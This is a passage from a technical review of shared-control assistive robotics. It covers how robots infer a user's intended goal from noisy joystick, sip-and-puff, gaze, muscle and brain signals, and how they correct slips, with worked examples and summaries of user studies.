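Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, describe a typical version. The robot lists the objects within reach and gives each the same probability. At every time step it then does the following:

1. It moves a little probability from each goal to the others, in case the person has changed their mind.
2. It calculates how likely the person would be to send the latest command if they wanted each goal.
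3. It multiplies each goal's probability by that likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

In symbols:

new P(goal) ∝ P(command | goal) × old P(goal)

The assumption about human error enters in the second step, where Jain and Argall use the noisily rational model. For each goal, the robot works out how it would move towards that goal and measures the angle between that movement and the person's command. The smaller the angle, the more probable the command is under that goal. The robot then multiplies this probability by a term based on the gripper's distance from the object, which makes closer objects more probable.

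In the cup-and-glass example with a slip rate of 30 per cent, each "left" multiplies the odds that the cup is the goal by 0.3/0.7. A second "left" lowers the cup's probability from 0.79 to 0.62, and a third lowers it to 0.41, which makes the glass the more likely goal.

People find this kind of inference difficult too. *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics* (Jain, 2019) describes an experiment in which 12 people watched a robot arm replay 30 movements that an expert had steered by joystick. Each scene contained two to four possible goals, and the observers said which one the arm was heading for. They were right more often than wrong but often unsure, and they were right less often when the expert had switched goals partway. An expert presumably makes few slips, so even skilled steering can leave the goal ambiguous for much of a movement.

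### From a belief to help

Policy blending, which Dragan and Srinivasa formalised in 2013, picks the most probable goal, plans a movement towards it and mixes that movement with the person's command:

motion = (1 − α) × person's command + α × robot's command

The robot's share of control, α, usually depends on how confident it is about the user's goal. Jain and Argall measure confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two leading goals. If the gap is 30 percentage points or less, the robot does not help. Its share peaks at 70 per cent once the gap exceeds 90 points.

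A robot with more than half the share of control can override the person. If the robot has a 70 per cent share and commands full speed to the right while the person commands full speed to the left, the arm moves right at 40 per cent of full speed. The person can then move the arm left only by pushing left long enough to change the robot's estimate of their goal.

Blending also gives no help when two goals are equally likely, even if the same movement would serve both. Javdani and colleagues took a different approach. As Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, summarise it, the person's goal is a hidden part of the situation and the joystick inputs are observations about it. The robot doesn't have to settle on one goal. It chooses the action a with the lowest expected cost across all of them:

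expected cost of a = Σ P(goal) × Q(a, goal)

Q(a, goal) is the total cost of taking action a now and then acting as well as possible for that goal. The cost can include a penalty for departing from the person's command. An exact solution would have to plan for everything the robot might learn later, which takes too much computation. Hindsight optimization simplifies the problem by assuming that the goal will become known after the next step. Under this assumption, the robot has no reason to move just to find out what the person wants.

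The table compares the two approaches for the person who slips 30 per cent of the time. The cup is 40 centimetres ahead of the gripper and 20 to the right, and the glass is equally far ahead and to the left. The cost is the remaining distance, and the gripper has barely moved. For blending, the robot's share rises in a straight line between Jain and Argall's two thresholds. (The formula printed in their paper would give the robot more than full control just below the upper one.)

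| "Left" inputs | Probability of the cup | Robot's share under blending | Robot's direction with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 58%, towards the cup | 22° right of straight ahead |
| 1 | 0.79 | 34%, towards the cup | 16° right |
| 2 | 0.62 | None | 7° right |
| 3 | 0.41 | None | 5° left |

The cup is 27 degrees to the right. A single slip turns the second robot only about 5 degrees, and the robot keeps moving forward, which is useful for either object. The blending robot loses much of its influence after one slip and stops helping after two.

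In Javdani and colleagues' user study, people finished their tasks faster and with less joystick input with this kind of policy than with blending. Their opinions were mixed, because some valued control more than speed. Jain also reports that users have tended to prefer blending and to find it easier to learn. When the robot's estimate of the goal is uncertain, blending lets the person's own command move the arm, which makes the arm easier to predict. That predictability may be less useful to someone who makes many slips, since the arm also reproduces the slips.

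### Fitting β to the user

The rationality coefficient β affects how much a command should change the robot's belief about the user's goal. Jain and Argall set β to 0.045 for everyone, after a search found that this value gave the best predictions on data from a pilot experiment.

In the dissertation, Jain fits β separately for each person. The person first steers the arm to several known goals without help. The robot then selects the β with the lowest log-loss, which is the average of −ln(probability assigned to the true goal). This measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. The loss at a given moment is 0.11 if the robot assigns the true goal a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it assigns 0.1.

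The study included 24 people without motor impairments and six with them: four with spinal cord injuries, one with muscular dystrophy and one with cerebral palsy. Half of each group used a three-axis joystick and half used a sip-and-puff tube. They fetched objects, poured and placed, and in some trials they deliberately changed goals partway. Jain compared predictions using each person's own β with predictions using other participants' values, and reported a benefit from fitting β individually.

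An invented example shows how much β can matter. Suppose the robot starts out 90 per cent sure that the user wants the cup, and each push points 20 degrees closer to the glass than to the cup. Each push then divides the odds that the user wants the cup by exp(20β). A β of 0.045 makes most sense if the angles are in degrees.

| β | Probability of the cup after one push | After three |
|---|---|---|
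| 0.09 (a steady user) | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 0.045 (the shared value) | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 0.02 (a shaky user) | 0.86 | 0.73 |

With the shared value, the robot gives up on the cup after three pushes from the shaky user, even though such pushes from that person are weak evidence. It also takes too long to follow the steady user to the glass.

Modelling joystick error may not improve goal inference in every task. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions of Jain and Argall's method on recordings of people steering a mobile robot through several kinds of task. One version used only the distance to each object and the other also modelled the joystick inputs with β, but their average accuracy was similar. The person in those tasks might want to pour, open a door or drive to another room, and a better model of joystick error could not compensate for a poor model of what people do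 with objects.

Fitting β to a particular user lets the robot trust that user's commands less, but β can't represent that the errors always go to the left or happen mainly when the person is tired. Capturing these patterns requires an explicit model of the user's slips.

### When does a repeated push show intent?

The fall from 0.79 to 0.41 assumes that slips are independent, meaning that one slip doesn't make the next more likely. Persistence is then strong evidence of intent, because three slips in a row happen only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

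Suppose instead that slips come in runs. The person still slips 30 per cent of the time overall, but after one slip the next push has an 80 per cent chance of being a slip too. To keep the overall rate at 30 per cent, a correct push must be followed by another correct one 91 per cent of the time.

| "Left" inputs | Cup, if slips are independent | Cup, if slips come in runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
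| 2 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.75 |

In the second case it takes 12 "left" inputs, rather than three, before the glass becomes more probable than the cup. If the joystick jams after the first push and repeats it, the later signals carry no information, and the probability should stay at 0.79 however long they last.

Tremor causes several errors in a row when the robot samples the joystick quickly. A hand that shakes five times a second spends a tenth of a second on each side per shake. A robot that reads the joystick 50 times a second would record five "lefts" during one swing to the left. If it treated them as five separate decisions, its estimated probability that the user wants the cup would fall from 0.90 to 0.12, then rise again as the hand swung back.

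Bias doesn't reverse like this, so a badly mounted joystick can make the robot steadily more certain of the wrong object.

Jain and Argall smooth the input by averaging it over two seconds. A jerk that lasts a fifth of a second makes up only a tenth of that average, and several cycles of tremor mostly cancel out. But the averages overlap, so the same jerk affects every update for two seconds. Their distance clue has a similar problem. If the gripper stops beside the glass while the person rests, its position counts as new evidence for the glass at each step.

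Jain and Argall also allow for changes of goal, assuming a 10 per cent chance of a change at each step. In the cup-and-glass example with independent slips, this assumption lowers the probability of the cup to 0.66 after one "left", 0.42 after two and 0.25 after three. The robot therefore follows a real change of mind sooner, but fewer slips are enough to mislead it. The assumption also keeps the probability of the cup from rising above about 0.92, however many times the person pushes right, so a later change of mind doesn't have to overcome near-certainty.

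A robot could reduce the problem by treating one continuous push of the joystick as a single input. Letting go and pushing left again is better evidence of the person's goal than holding the joystick left, because the person has had a chance to correct a slip. However, someone who misunderstands the controls will still push the same way again.

### Input that fits no known goal

Suppose the cup and the glass are on the robot's list of goals, but the person wants to open the fridge door, which is not. Blending and hindsight optimization both divide all the probability among the listed goals, so one listed goal always seems most likely and the robot steers towards it. Jonnavittula and colleagues point out that this happens however many times the person tries to open the fridge.

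Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, use β to detect such cases. They estimate a separate β for each known goal from how far the person's path departs from the best path to it:

β = t × k / (2 × (λ + excess cost))

The excess cost is the cost of the path so far, plus the lowest possible cost of finishing from the current position, minus the lowest possible cost of the whole path from the start. Here t is the number of time steps and k is the number of dimensions the person controls. The constant λ keeps β from becoming infinite when the path is perfect. Dividing the excess cost by time matters because a long movement gives even a good operator more chances to stray.

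The robot then gives the person a share of control equal to 1/β, or full control if β is 1 or less. For example, after 20 steps in three dimensions, an excess cost of 5 gives a β of about 6 if λ is very small, so the person has about 17 per cent of the control. An excess cost of 60 gives a β of 0.5, and the robot stops helping. If β falls below a threshold for every known goal, the robot asks for demonstrations of the new task and learns a cost function from them by inverse reinforcement learning.

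Blending based on the gap between the top two probabilities can't account for a path that fits every goal badly. If the path fits the cup badly and the glass even worse, the cup may still have a probability of 95 per cent. The β for each goal measures how well that goal explains the path, regardless of how well the other goals do.

Zurek and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-jointed arm that people controlled with a keyboard. People moved the arm to a goal known to the robot in one task and to an unknown goal in another. In a third, they poured from a cup at an unknown location. The researchers compared the method with no assistance and with a blending method that fixed β at 1 and took more control as the arm neared the predicted goal. In an expert's trial, the paths to both unknown locations passed close to a known goal. There the blending method took over and pulled the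 arm towards the known goal, so the expert had to counteract the pull.

In the user study, the new method did about as well as blending when the robot knew the goal. On the two unknown tasks, it required significantly less effort than blending and led to smaller errors (Zurek and colleagues give p-values of .0005 and .005). Before the robot had learned the new tasks, its users did about as well as people with no assistance, as expected, since the robot had handed back control. After learning, the method made both tasks take less effort than they did without assistance. The pouring task shows why smooth motion is a poor measure of success. Blending appeared more efficient there than the other methods, apparently because it led people smoothly to the wrong place and prevented them from pouring.

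Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that an extremely noisy operator attempting a known task might appear to be doing something novel. The robot would then withdraw its help from someone who needs it badly and ask them to demonstrate a task it has already learned. It could lower the threshold for users whose β is also low when they steer to an assigned goal, but it would then miss more of their new goals.

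A robot can also use repetition to tell clumsiness from a new goal. SARI, a system by Jonnavittula and colleagues, starts without a list of goals and relies on people repeating important tasks, such as opening the fridge, from day to day. It compresses the current commands and arm positions into a compact description of the task. A learned policy then outputs what the person did in similar situations, and a second network, the discriminator, estimates whether the current attempt resembles any earlier one. If it does, the robot takes more control. Otherwise, the robot hands control back to the person.

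Repetition should help SARI learn the task rather than random slips, because the slips differ between attempts while the route to the fridge door stays roughly the same. But habitual errors also repeat, so if someone always swings the arm wide because of a stiff muscle, SARI may learn the detour as their preferred route. Jonnavittula and colleagues want the robot to copy personal routes because some people take the long way round to avoid obstacles.

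The SARI paper proves that the arm's distance from where the person wants it eventually stays within a limit, and simulations support this result. The limit depends on how closely the current task resembles one the robot has learned and on how variable the person's commands are, so noisy and steady users get different guarantees even on a task the robot has seen before. In three user studies, SARI matched existing methods on known tasks and did better on new ones. Two of the studies involved people without disabilities, and the third was a pilot with one disabled person who regularly operates a wheelchair-mounted arm.

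### Using the scene to interpret the motion

Casper, the system that Liu and colleagues built, draws on general knowledge about what people do with objects. In their example, someone moves a jar of pasta towards a laptop and a cooking pot. Even if the jar is closer to the laptop, the person probably means to pour the pasta into the pot.

Casper uses a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input. While the person steers, the model lists plausible tasks, such as picking up a jar or pouring into a pan. It then uses recent camera images, with arrows marking how the gripper has moved, to choose the most likely task. Casper runs several of these queries in parallel and suggests a task only if enough answers agree. The person accepts or rejects the suggestion with a key press. If they accept, Casper carries out the task itself.

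Thirteen people without disabilities used a mobile robot to fetch and pour pasta, move toys and open doors.

| Method | Average success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Casper | 88.9% | 218.5 s |
| No assistance | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Jain and Argall's method, using distance only | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| Assistance towards the nearest object | 40.3% | 248.0 s |

Both older methods did much worse than no assistance, which supports Jain and Argall's warning that helping towards the wrong goal can be worse than not helping. These methods handle only grasping, so Liu and colleagues had Casper predict the type of action while the older method chose the object. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the older methods work for simple reaching.

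Casper has no explicit model of execution error. It relies on a long enough stretch of motion to show where the person is heading, and on common sense to resolve the rest. In a test on recorded movements, its accuracy rose with the length of the recording up to about 100 time steps and then levelled off. A brief slip is unlikely to matter over such a stretch, but a steady pull to one side could make every query return the same wrong object. Agreement between the answers shows that the model interprets the motion consistently, but the motion may still not match what the person meant.

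Inferring goals from common sense also makes unusual goals harder to recognize. Someone who wants to put the pasta jar down beside the laptop may have to reject a suggestion to pour the pasta into the pot. The key press keeps the robot from acting on the wrong goal, provided the person can press the right key. Liu and colleagues say the next step is to test Casper with people who have motor or cognitive disabilities.

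### Adding gaze to arm motion

People usually look at an object before they reach for it, and looking doesn't require a steady hand. Fuchs and Belardinelli (2021), in *Gaze-Based Intention Estimation for Shared Autonomy in Pick-and-Place Tasks*, call eye movements the earliest and most reliable behavioural cue to intention. Their models predicted people's next actions well in a simulated teleoperation task, including for new users and new arrangements of objects.

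The controller in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* combines gaze with the direction of motion to infer the operator's goal. It counts only fixations, when the gaze stays fairly still for at least a tenth of a second. For each object, it multiplies the likelihood of the gaze by the likelihood of the motion, using a bell curve for each. It also keeps some weight on its previous estimate, so one erratic input can't rule an object out.

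The controller measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its belief, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −Σ P(goal) × log P(goal) / log(number of goals)

H is 1 when all the goals are equally probable and 0 when one is certain. The controller repeatedly plans a few steps ahead, giving a weight of H to following the person's command and 1 − H to approaching the goals. The second weight is divided among the goals in proportion to their probabilities. The method therefore combines a gradual form of blending with the expected-cost approach. If one of six objects has a probability of 90 per cent and the others have 2 per cent each, the goals get a total weight of about 0.73.

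The formula can give the goals too much weight when two of the six objects are equally likely and the other four are ruled out. H is then only 0.39, so the goals get a weight of 0.61 even though the robot cannot tell which of the two objects the person wants. Because the cost grows with the square of the distance, the robot is drawn to the point midway between them.

Twenty people with an average age of 22 used a game controller to pick three items from a container in a set order. With the new method, they took 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 seconds with a method that took over only when the gripper came close to the object. A third method, which weighted all the objects by distance, took 24.7 seconds and often pulled the gripper towards the wrong one. The new method also needed less than half as much joystick input as either alternative, and its confidence in an object reached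 90 per cent within 2.6 seconds on average.

The method that took 11.2 seconds was given the person's target object in advance, so the new controller's advantage over it must come from helping earlier rather than from predicting the target more accurately. Participants rated the two about equally for control and predictability. The experiment did not compare using both gaze and motion with using motion alone, so it doesn't show how much gaze contributed.

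Modelling motion with a bell curve assumes that execution errors scatter around the right direction, with no lasting bias. Multiplying the two likelihoods also assumes that, for a given goal, errors in gaze and errors in motion are unrelated. This second assumption fails when the gripper drifts towards the glass and the person looks there to avoid a collision. The controller would then count one slip twice, as a movement towards the glass and as a look at it.

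## Can a robot learn one person's errors and correct them?

A robot can tolerate slips by inferring the user's goal. It can also try to correct each command before acting on it if it knows how that user tends to err, such as how fast their hand shakes, how often their soft puffs come out hard, or which way they think the joystick works.

### Filtering out tremor

Tremor is the easiest of these errors to repair, because a low-pass filter can weaken it while letting slower steering through. For the simplest kind of filter, the share of an oscillation that gets through is:

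share = 1 / √(1 + (f / c)²)

Here f is the oscillation's frequency and c is the filter's cut-off frequency, both in cycles per second. The table compares three cut-offs for a tremor at 5 cycles per second and side-to-side steering at 0.3 cycles per second.

| Cut-off | Tremor that gets through | Steering that gets through | Time for a sudden stop to take 90% effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 99% | 0.18 s |
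| 1 | 20% | 96% | 0.37 s |
| 0.5 | 10% | 86% | 0.73 s |

Stronger filtering makes the arm respond more slowly. With the lowest cut-off, an arm moving at 10 centimetres per second would coast about 3 centimetres after the user let go, and might hit the glass. A filter that removes only frequencies close to the user's tremor would delay other movements less, but the robot would have to measure the tremor first, and the filter would work badly if the tremor's frequency changed.

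According to Nejati Javaremi and colleagues, most earlier robotics work on noisy input filtered or smoothed continuous signals. Filtering doesn't help when someone using a sip-and-puff tube puffs too hard, because a single wrong puff has no repeating pattern to filter out.

### A model of one person's slips

Gopinath and colleagues designed their model for this kind of problem. It consists of three probability distributions, all specific to the user:

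- The plan is what the user would do next in the current situation, such as move forward or switch mode.
- The mapping is which input they think produces that action, such as a soft puff for moving forward.
- The distortion is which input the device measures when they intend a particular one, such as a hard puff when they meant a soft one.

Wrong beliefs about the controls belong to the mapping, while motor errors and equipment faults belong to the distortion. When the device measures an input, the robot works backwards to the action:

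P(action | measured) ∝ P(action) × Σ P(measured | intended) × P(intended | action)

P(action) comes from the plan, and the sum runs over every input the user might have intended.

Suppose a user wants either to move forward, which takes a soft puff, or to switch mode, which takes a hard one. In this invented example, they remember the right puff 95 per cent of the time. Their soft puffs come out hard 15 per cent of the time, and their hard puffs come out hard 90 per cent of the time. If they want to move forward, the probability that the device measures a hard puff is:

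0.15 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 ≈ 0.19

If they want to switch mode, it is about 0.86. The conclusion still depends heavily on the plan:

| Probability of "forward" before the hard puff | Probability of "forward" after it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 99% | 96% |

The robot intervenes only if the most probable action calls for a different input from the one it measured and the entropy of its estimate is below a threshold. Entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.92 when the probability of "forward" is 66 per cent and 0.26 when it is 96 per cent. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot would therefore intervene only in the last row, either blocking the hard puff or replacing it with a soft one.

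The model can also estimate why the user made the error. If the user gave a hard puff but wanted to move forward, there is a 76 per cent chance that they slipped and a 24 per cent chance that they misremembered the controls. The robot makes the same correction either way, but it could use these estimates to decide whether to remind the user how the controls work.

Two short tests measure the mapping and the distortion. In the mapping test, a screen shows an action and the user chooses the sip or puff that they think produces it. In the distortion test, the screen shows the name of a sip or puff and the user produces it without feedback. The user doesn't need to know what each sip or puff does in the distortion test, so a wrong reading there points to their breath or the device rather than to their understanding.

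### Does correcting slips help?

Gopinath and colleagues tested the method with ten people, who used a sip-and-puff tube to steer a simulated robot along a path. At any moment, the robot could either move along one of two axes or turn. Each person made 12 attempts without help, 12 with blocking and 12 with correction. There were 360 attempts in all, each lasting up to 50 seconds.

Correction gave the shortest times, significantly increased success and significantly reduced workload. Blocking took longer than no help. There were three modes, so two steps in one direction led to the same mode as one step in the other. Without help, participants who switched in the wrong direction could therefore reach the right mode by doing so again. Blocking stopped them at the first step until they found the correct input. Participants still rated blocking easier and more efficient than no help.

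The paper doesn't report whether any of the ten participants had a motor impairment. The follow-up by Nejati Javaremi and colleagues lists testing people with spinal cord injuries as a new contribution, which suggests the original participants had no such injuries.

The software also had the best path in advance, including the five mode switches that each attempt required. The robot was therefore nearly certain what the user should do next, as in the last row of the table. It could have steered by itself, and it would have "corrected" anyone who deliberately chose another route. The experiment is good evidence that correcting slips helps people, but it barely tests whether a robot can recognise slips when it doesn't know the user's plan.

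Gopinath and colleagues say that correction reduced users' work without their noticing, which would also give them little chance to learn from their errors. They suggest using blocking to train users, and correction when success matters more, such as when crossing a street in a powered wheelchair. In their simulations, both kinds of help became less useful as users became more confused about the mapping, so users may need some training before either works well.

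### Trying it on a real arm

Nejati Javaremi and colleagues removed the need for a known plan when they adapted the method to a real robot arm. Their system predicts where each command would take the gripper and lets the command through unless the gripper would hit a known object. In that case, it rules out the commanded action, on the assumption that nobody intends a collision, and estimates which other action the user meant. The estimate depends partly on timing, because users are more likely to repeat a command they gave a moment ago. If the estimate is too uncertain, the system blocks the command.

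A 40-year-old woman and a 58-year-old man with spinal cord injuries each tried twice to move a cup with assistance and twice without it. They had 13 collisions without assistance and none with it. With assistance, the man's average time fell from 492 to 351 seconds, but the average number of mode switches rose from about 130 to 190. He succeeded only once in each condition. Both participants found the robot obstructive.

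The rise in mode switches may come from the system's corrections or from wrong guesses about what the man meant. The collision test also misses a common slip, switching the mode by accident with a hard puff, because this doesn't move the arm.

Calibration was difficult too. The mapping test confused the woman, and the resulting model of her was noisy even though she could operate the arm. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues recommend tests closer to real use, because the robot may otherwise learn errors that the user makes only in the test.

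*Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance* presents a newer approach, in which a neural network infers the intended sip or puff without information about the user's plan. The network learns patterns over time and needs relatively little data.

### When the user has the wrong idea of the machine

Reddy and colleagues explain errors differently. They assume that people choose sensible actions for the machine they think they are controlling, but that their internal model (what they expect their commands to do) is wrong. Their method has three steps:

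1. The user performs several tasks with known goals.
2. An algorithm looks for the physics under which the user's inputs would have been close to the best ones for those goals.
3. For each new input, the robot predicts the result the user expects and takes the action that really produces it.

In symbols, the robot chooses the action a that minimises:

D(result the user expects from their input ‖ real result of a)

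D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If a user has the joystick directions reversed and pushes left expecting the arm to go right, the robot moves it right. The robot can do this without inferring whether the user wants the cup or the glass.

An algorithm can't learn what a user believes their inputs do from a single known task. If someone only ever fetches the cup, all their inputs are consistent with a belief that every input leads to the cup. Tasks with different goals rule this out. In simulations on a grid with 49 possible targets, the algorithm estimated the user's beliefs more accurately as the number of known tasks grew. In another simulation, the user kept overshooting because they ignored inertia, and the algorithm correctly inferred this.

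Reddy and colleagues also used the learned beliefs to infer what a simulated user wanted in new tasks. This worked much better than an algorithm that tried to learn the user's beliefs and rewards together, which is consistent with the proof that behaviour alone can't separate errors from goals.

In the Lunar Lander study, the known tasks were nine landing sites, and each player played 45 games with assistance and 45 without. The algorithm compared 100 random settings of the game's physics and found that a slower game best explained people's inputs. With assistance, players succeeded significantly more often, crashed significantly less, and felt that the game carried out their intended actions better.

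However, the assistance used a model learned from all the previous players, not one fitted to each person. The researchers later found that each player's own games led to the same model, which means the players shared a misunderstanding. The study doesn't test whether the method can help people whose misunderstandings differ.

The players may also have understood the game but reacted too slowly. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would help anyone who fires the engines late, whatever they believe about gravity. Players performed 84 actions a minute with assistance and 18 without it, perhaps because they had more time to respond. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people may know the real physics but fall back on a simpler model because they cannot plan with the real one. Asking players to predict where the craft would go, without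 steering it, could help distinguish a wrong belief from a slow reaction.

### What happens if the robot picks the wrong explanation?

A robot that translates beliefs responds to a given input in a given situation the same way every time. This suits someone who always has the joystick backwards, but not someone whose hand occasionally jerks. Suppose a user means to push right ten times, but three pushes come out left. If the robot moves left whenever it receives "left", it makes three wrong moves. Translating "left" into "right" fixes those three, but then the user can no longer move left on purpose.

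A robot that assumes every error is a slip has the opposite problem. It can catch an occasional jerk because the movement doesn't fit the user's plan. But if the user steadily pushes the wrong way because of a false belief, the robot will either block them repeatedly or, if it doesn't know the plan, allow every wrong push.

| What is happening | A robot that corrects slips | A robot that translates beliefs |
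|---|---|---|
| The hand sometimes jerks the wrong way | Can correct it if the plan is clear | Can't tell a jerk from a deliberate push |
| The user has the joystick reversed | Blocks or corrects again and again, or misses the error | Corrects it consistently |
| The user expects the arm to stop sooner than it does | Has no way to represent the error | Can adjust the speed |
| The user wants an unexpected object | May "correct" a deliberate choice | Follows the user |

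Gopinath and colleagues' model can represent a reversed joystick through its mapping distribution if the confusion shows up in the mapping test. It doesn't cover beliefs about momentum or gravity, because it describes only which input the user thinks produces which action. Gopinath and colleagues point out that methods like Reddy and colleagues' attribute every poor command to a wrong internal model.

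Practice can also make a correction harmful. Once a user learns which way the joystick moves the arm, they will start pushing it the right way, and a robot that still reverses their commands will move the arm the wrong way. Reddy and colleagues assume that the user's beliefs don't change, which is more reasonable for experienced users than for beginners.

Errors that look like noise may come from wrong expectations about how a device will respond. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, studied monkeys that controlled a device with their brain activity. A mismatch between the monkeys' internal models and the real device explained roughly 65 per cent of their movement errors.

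*Constraints on neural redundancy* describes the method behind this kind of estimate. The researchers assume that the animal aims straight at the target from where it believes the cursor is. Because vision is delayed, the animal has to estimate the cursor's position from what it last saw and the commands it has sent since. The researchers then look for the internal model that best fits the brain activity. The result depends on the assumption about aim, which researchers also use to train brain-controlled devices.

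### Training a device to read intended movements

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a cursor or a robot. The program that does this, called a decoder, learns from examples of brain activity paired with the movement the user intended. As *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning* explains, researchers can treat a healthy user's visible movements as the intended ones, but they have to infer the intentions of someone who can't move.

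A method called ReFIT assumes that the user always meant to move towards the target. *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* describes how researchers used it with monkeys that controlled a virtual hand:

1. The monkey makes about 200 attempts to reach targets with an initial decoder.
2. The researchers change the direction of each recorded velocity so that it points towards the target. If the hand was already inside the target, they set the velocity to zero.
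3. They retrain the decoder to produce these corrected velocities from the recorded brain activity.

For example, if a cursor moved diagonally up and to the right when the target was directly to the right, the method would relabel that moment as a movement to the right at the same speed. The decoder needs the target locations only for retraining.

ReFIT adapts the decoder to whatever brain activity the user produces when trying to reach the target, so it doesn't have to determine whether the decoder misread the brain activity or the user misunderstood the decoder. But it treats every detour as an error. If someone steered around an obstacle during training, the decoder would learn to map that brain activity to movement straight through the obstacle.

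*Leveraging neural dynamics to extend functional lifetime of brain-machine interfaces* describes another way to estimate intention, using a variant of ReFIT trained on ordinary arm movements. If a monkey's arm curves on its way to the target, the variant is trained as if the monkey had meant to reach straight. It performed as well as ReFIT without a separate training session under brain control.

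*Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling* estimates the intended movement by calculating the best command for the task at each moment, given penalties for missing the target and for control effort. This method fits more naturally with Todorov and Jordan's theory that people correct only deviations that affect the goal. Researchers still have to know the goal and choose the right penalties.

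The relabelling also works with newer decoders. In *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates achieves high-velocity prosthetic finger movements*, relabelling improved a neural-network decoder on every measure in two monkeys. In one monkey, the retrained network's throughput, which combines speed and accuracy, was 62 per cent higher than that of an older kind of decoder retrained with ReFIT. Both decoders used the same assumption about intention, so that gain probably came from the network.

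### Reading the error from the brain

A brain-computer interface may be able to detect when a user thinks a movement is going wrong, which an observer can't see from a joystick. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (Gontier, Hockeimer et al., 2026) studied four people with spinal cord injuries who had electrodes in their motor cortex. The researchers counted any movement of the cursor away from its target as an error and trained a program to recognise the accompanying brain activity. The activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the cursor began to move away, perhaps because people could see that it was about to go off course.

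Three of the four then used the program while controlling a cursor. Whenever the program detected an error, it cut the cursor's speed to 30 per cent. All three found the task easier, but other benefits varied. One person improved on every measure, while another, who already succeeded nearly every time, improved on only some.

Slowing the cursor, unlike blocking it, lets people see the effect of their commands and correct them. Slower movement alone could explain part of the benefit, but Gontier and colleagues consider this unlikely because the cursor's average speed often didn't fall significantly.

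The signal might help distinguish a slip from a wrong choice. Someone who mistakes the glass for the cup and steers smoothly towards it would probably not produce an error signal, because the cursor or arm is going where they want. The study didn't test this, since the participants had assigned targets. The program also can't tell which way to correct the movement, and it needs recalibration every day.

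### AI copilots for brain-controlled devices

Electrodes on the scalp avoid brain surgery but give a much noisier signal. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) used software "copilots" to compensate for the noise. They tested three healthy people and a man whose legs were completely paralysed. He moved a cursor left, right or up by trying to move his left leg, right leg or both, and down by keeping still.

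The cursor copilot estimates the probability of each of nine possible targets from the cursor's path and the decoded commands, then pulls the cursor towards the likely ones. Lee and colleagues trained it on simulated commands, so it didn't need a record of each person's errors. It therefore depends more on information about the possible goals than about the user.

The copilot raised the number of targets reached per minute by a factor of 2.3 for the healthy participants and 4.3 for the paralysed man. The abstract of the published version, quoted by Special Education Today, gives 3.9 for him. People didn't touch the target significantly sooner with the copilot, but the median time to settle on it after first touching it fell from 4.74 to 0.05 seconds. So the copilot helped mainly with fine control near the target, where the goal is easiest to guess. Lee and colleagues note that it inferred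 the goal correctly on every successful trial, but this is nearly true by definition, since a trial succeeded only if the cursor reached the right target.

The copilot for a robot arm uses a simpler rule. A camera finds coloured blocks and the crosses where they belong, and the arm automatically picks up a block when it comes within 2.54 centimetres of it. The arm puts the block down when it comes equally close to a cross. Without the copilot, people had to hover over a place to pick up or release a block. The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) gives the number of attempts in which each person moved the right block to the right cross:

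| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The copilot made the task possible for the paralysed man, but he still failed more than two-thirds of the time. One weakness is that the rule treats closeness to a block as intent to pick it up, so an arm that drifts over the wrong block will pick it up. In a longer task, where people could undo such errors, 93 per cent of the man's blocks ended up in the right place. He took a median of 392 seconds to move four blocks, compared with 136 seconds for the healthy participants.

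These results come from people whose brain signals the decoder could already read fairly well. According to the supplement, two other people with paraplegia didn't continue after the first day because their attempted leg movements didn't produce a clear enough signal. Other movements might have worked better, but the researchers didn't look for any. A copilot that infers goals from decoded commands needs those commands to carry some information about what the user wants.

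### Keeping misread signals from moving the robot

Giving an important command its own signal can reduce the harm from errors. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025), a person with paralysed arms and legs used a brain-controlled cursor to set a vehicle's speed and steering. The final version added a separate "click" for braking to a full stop. With this version, the person drove through a simulated town as proficiently as people without motor impairments.

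Muscle signals are another option for people who can't use a joystick. Yang, Hodgson and colleagues made sleeves that detect the faint muscle activity that can remain when someone tries to move a paralysed hand (*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, 2026). A man with quadriplegia used them at home for 12 days to control a mobile robot for tasks such as drinking and opening doors.

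The system guesses the intended gesture many times a second and treats any guess with less than 75 per cent confidence as "rest". It sends a command only when at least 6 of the last 11 guesses agree, which takes about a quarter to nearly half a second. If each guess had an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, at least 6 of 11 would agree on a wrong gesture at most about 3 times in 10,000. The risk is probably higher, because neighbouring guesses use overlapping stretches of the signal and tend to be wrong together. Yang and colleagues report that unintended movements were rare and usually small.

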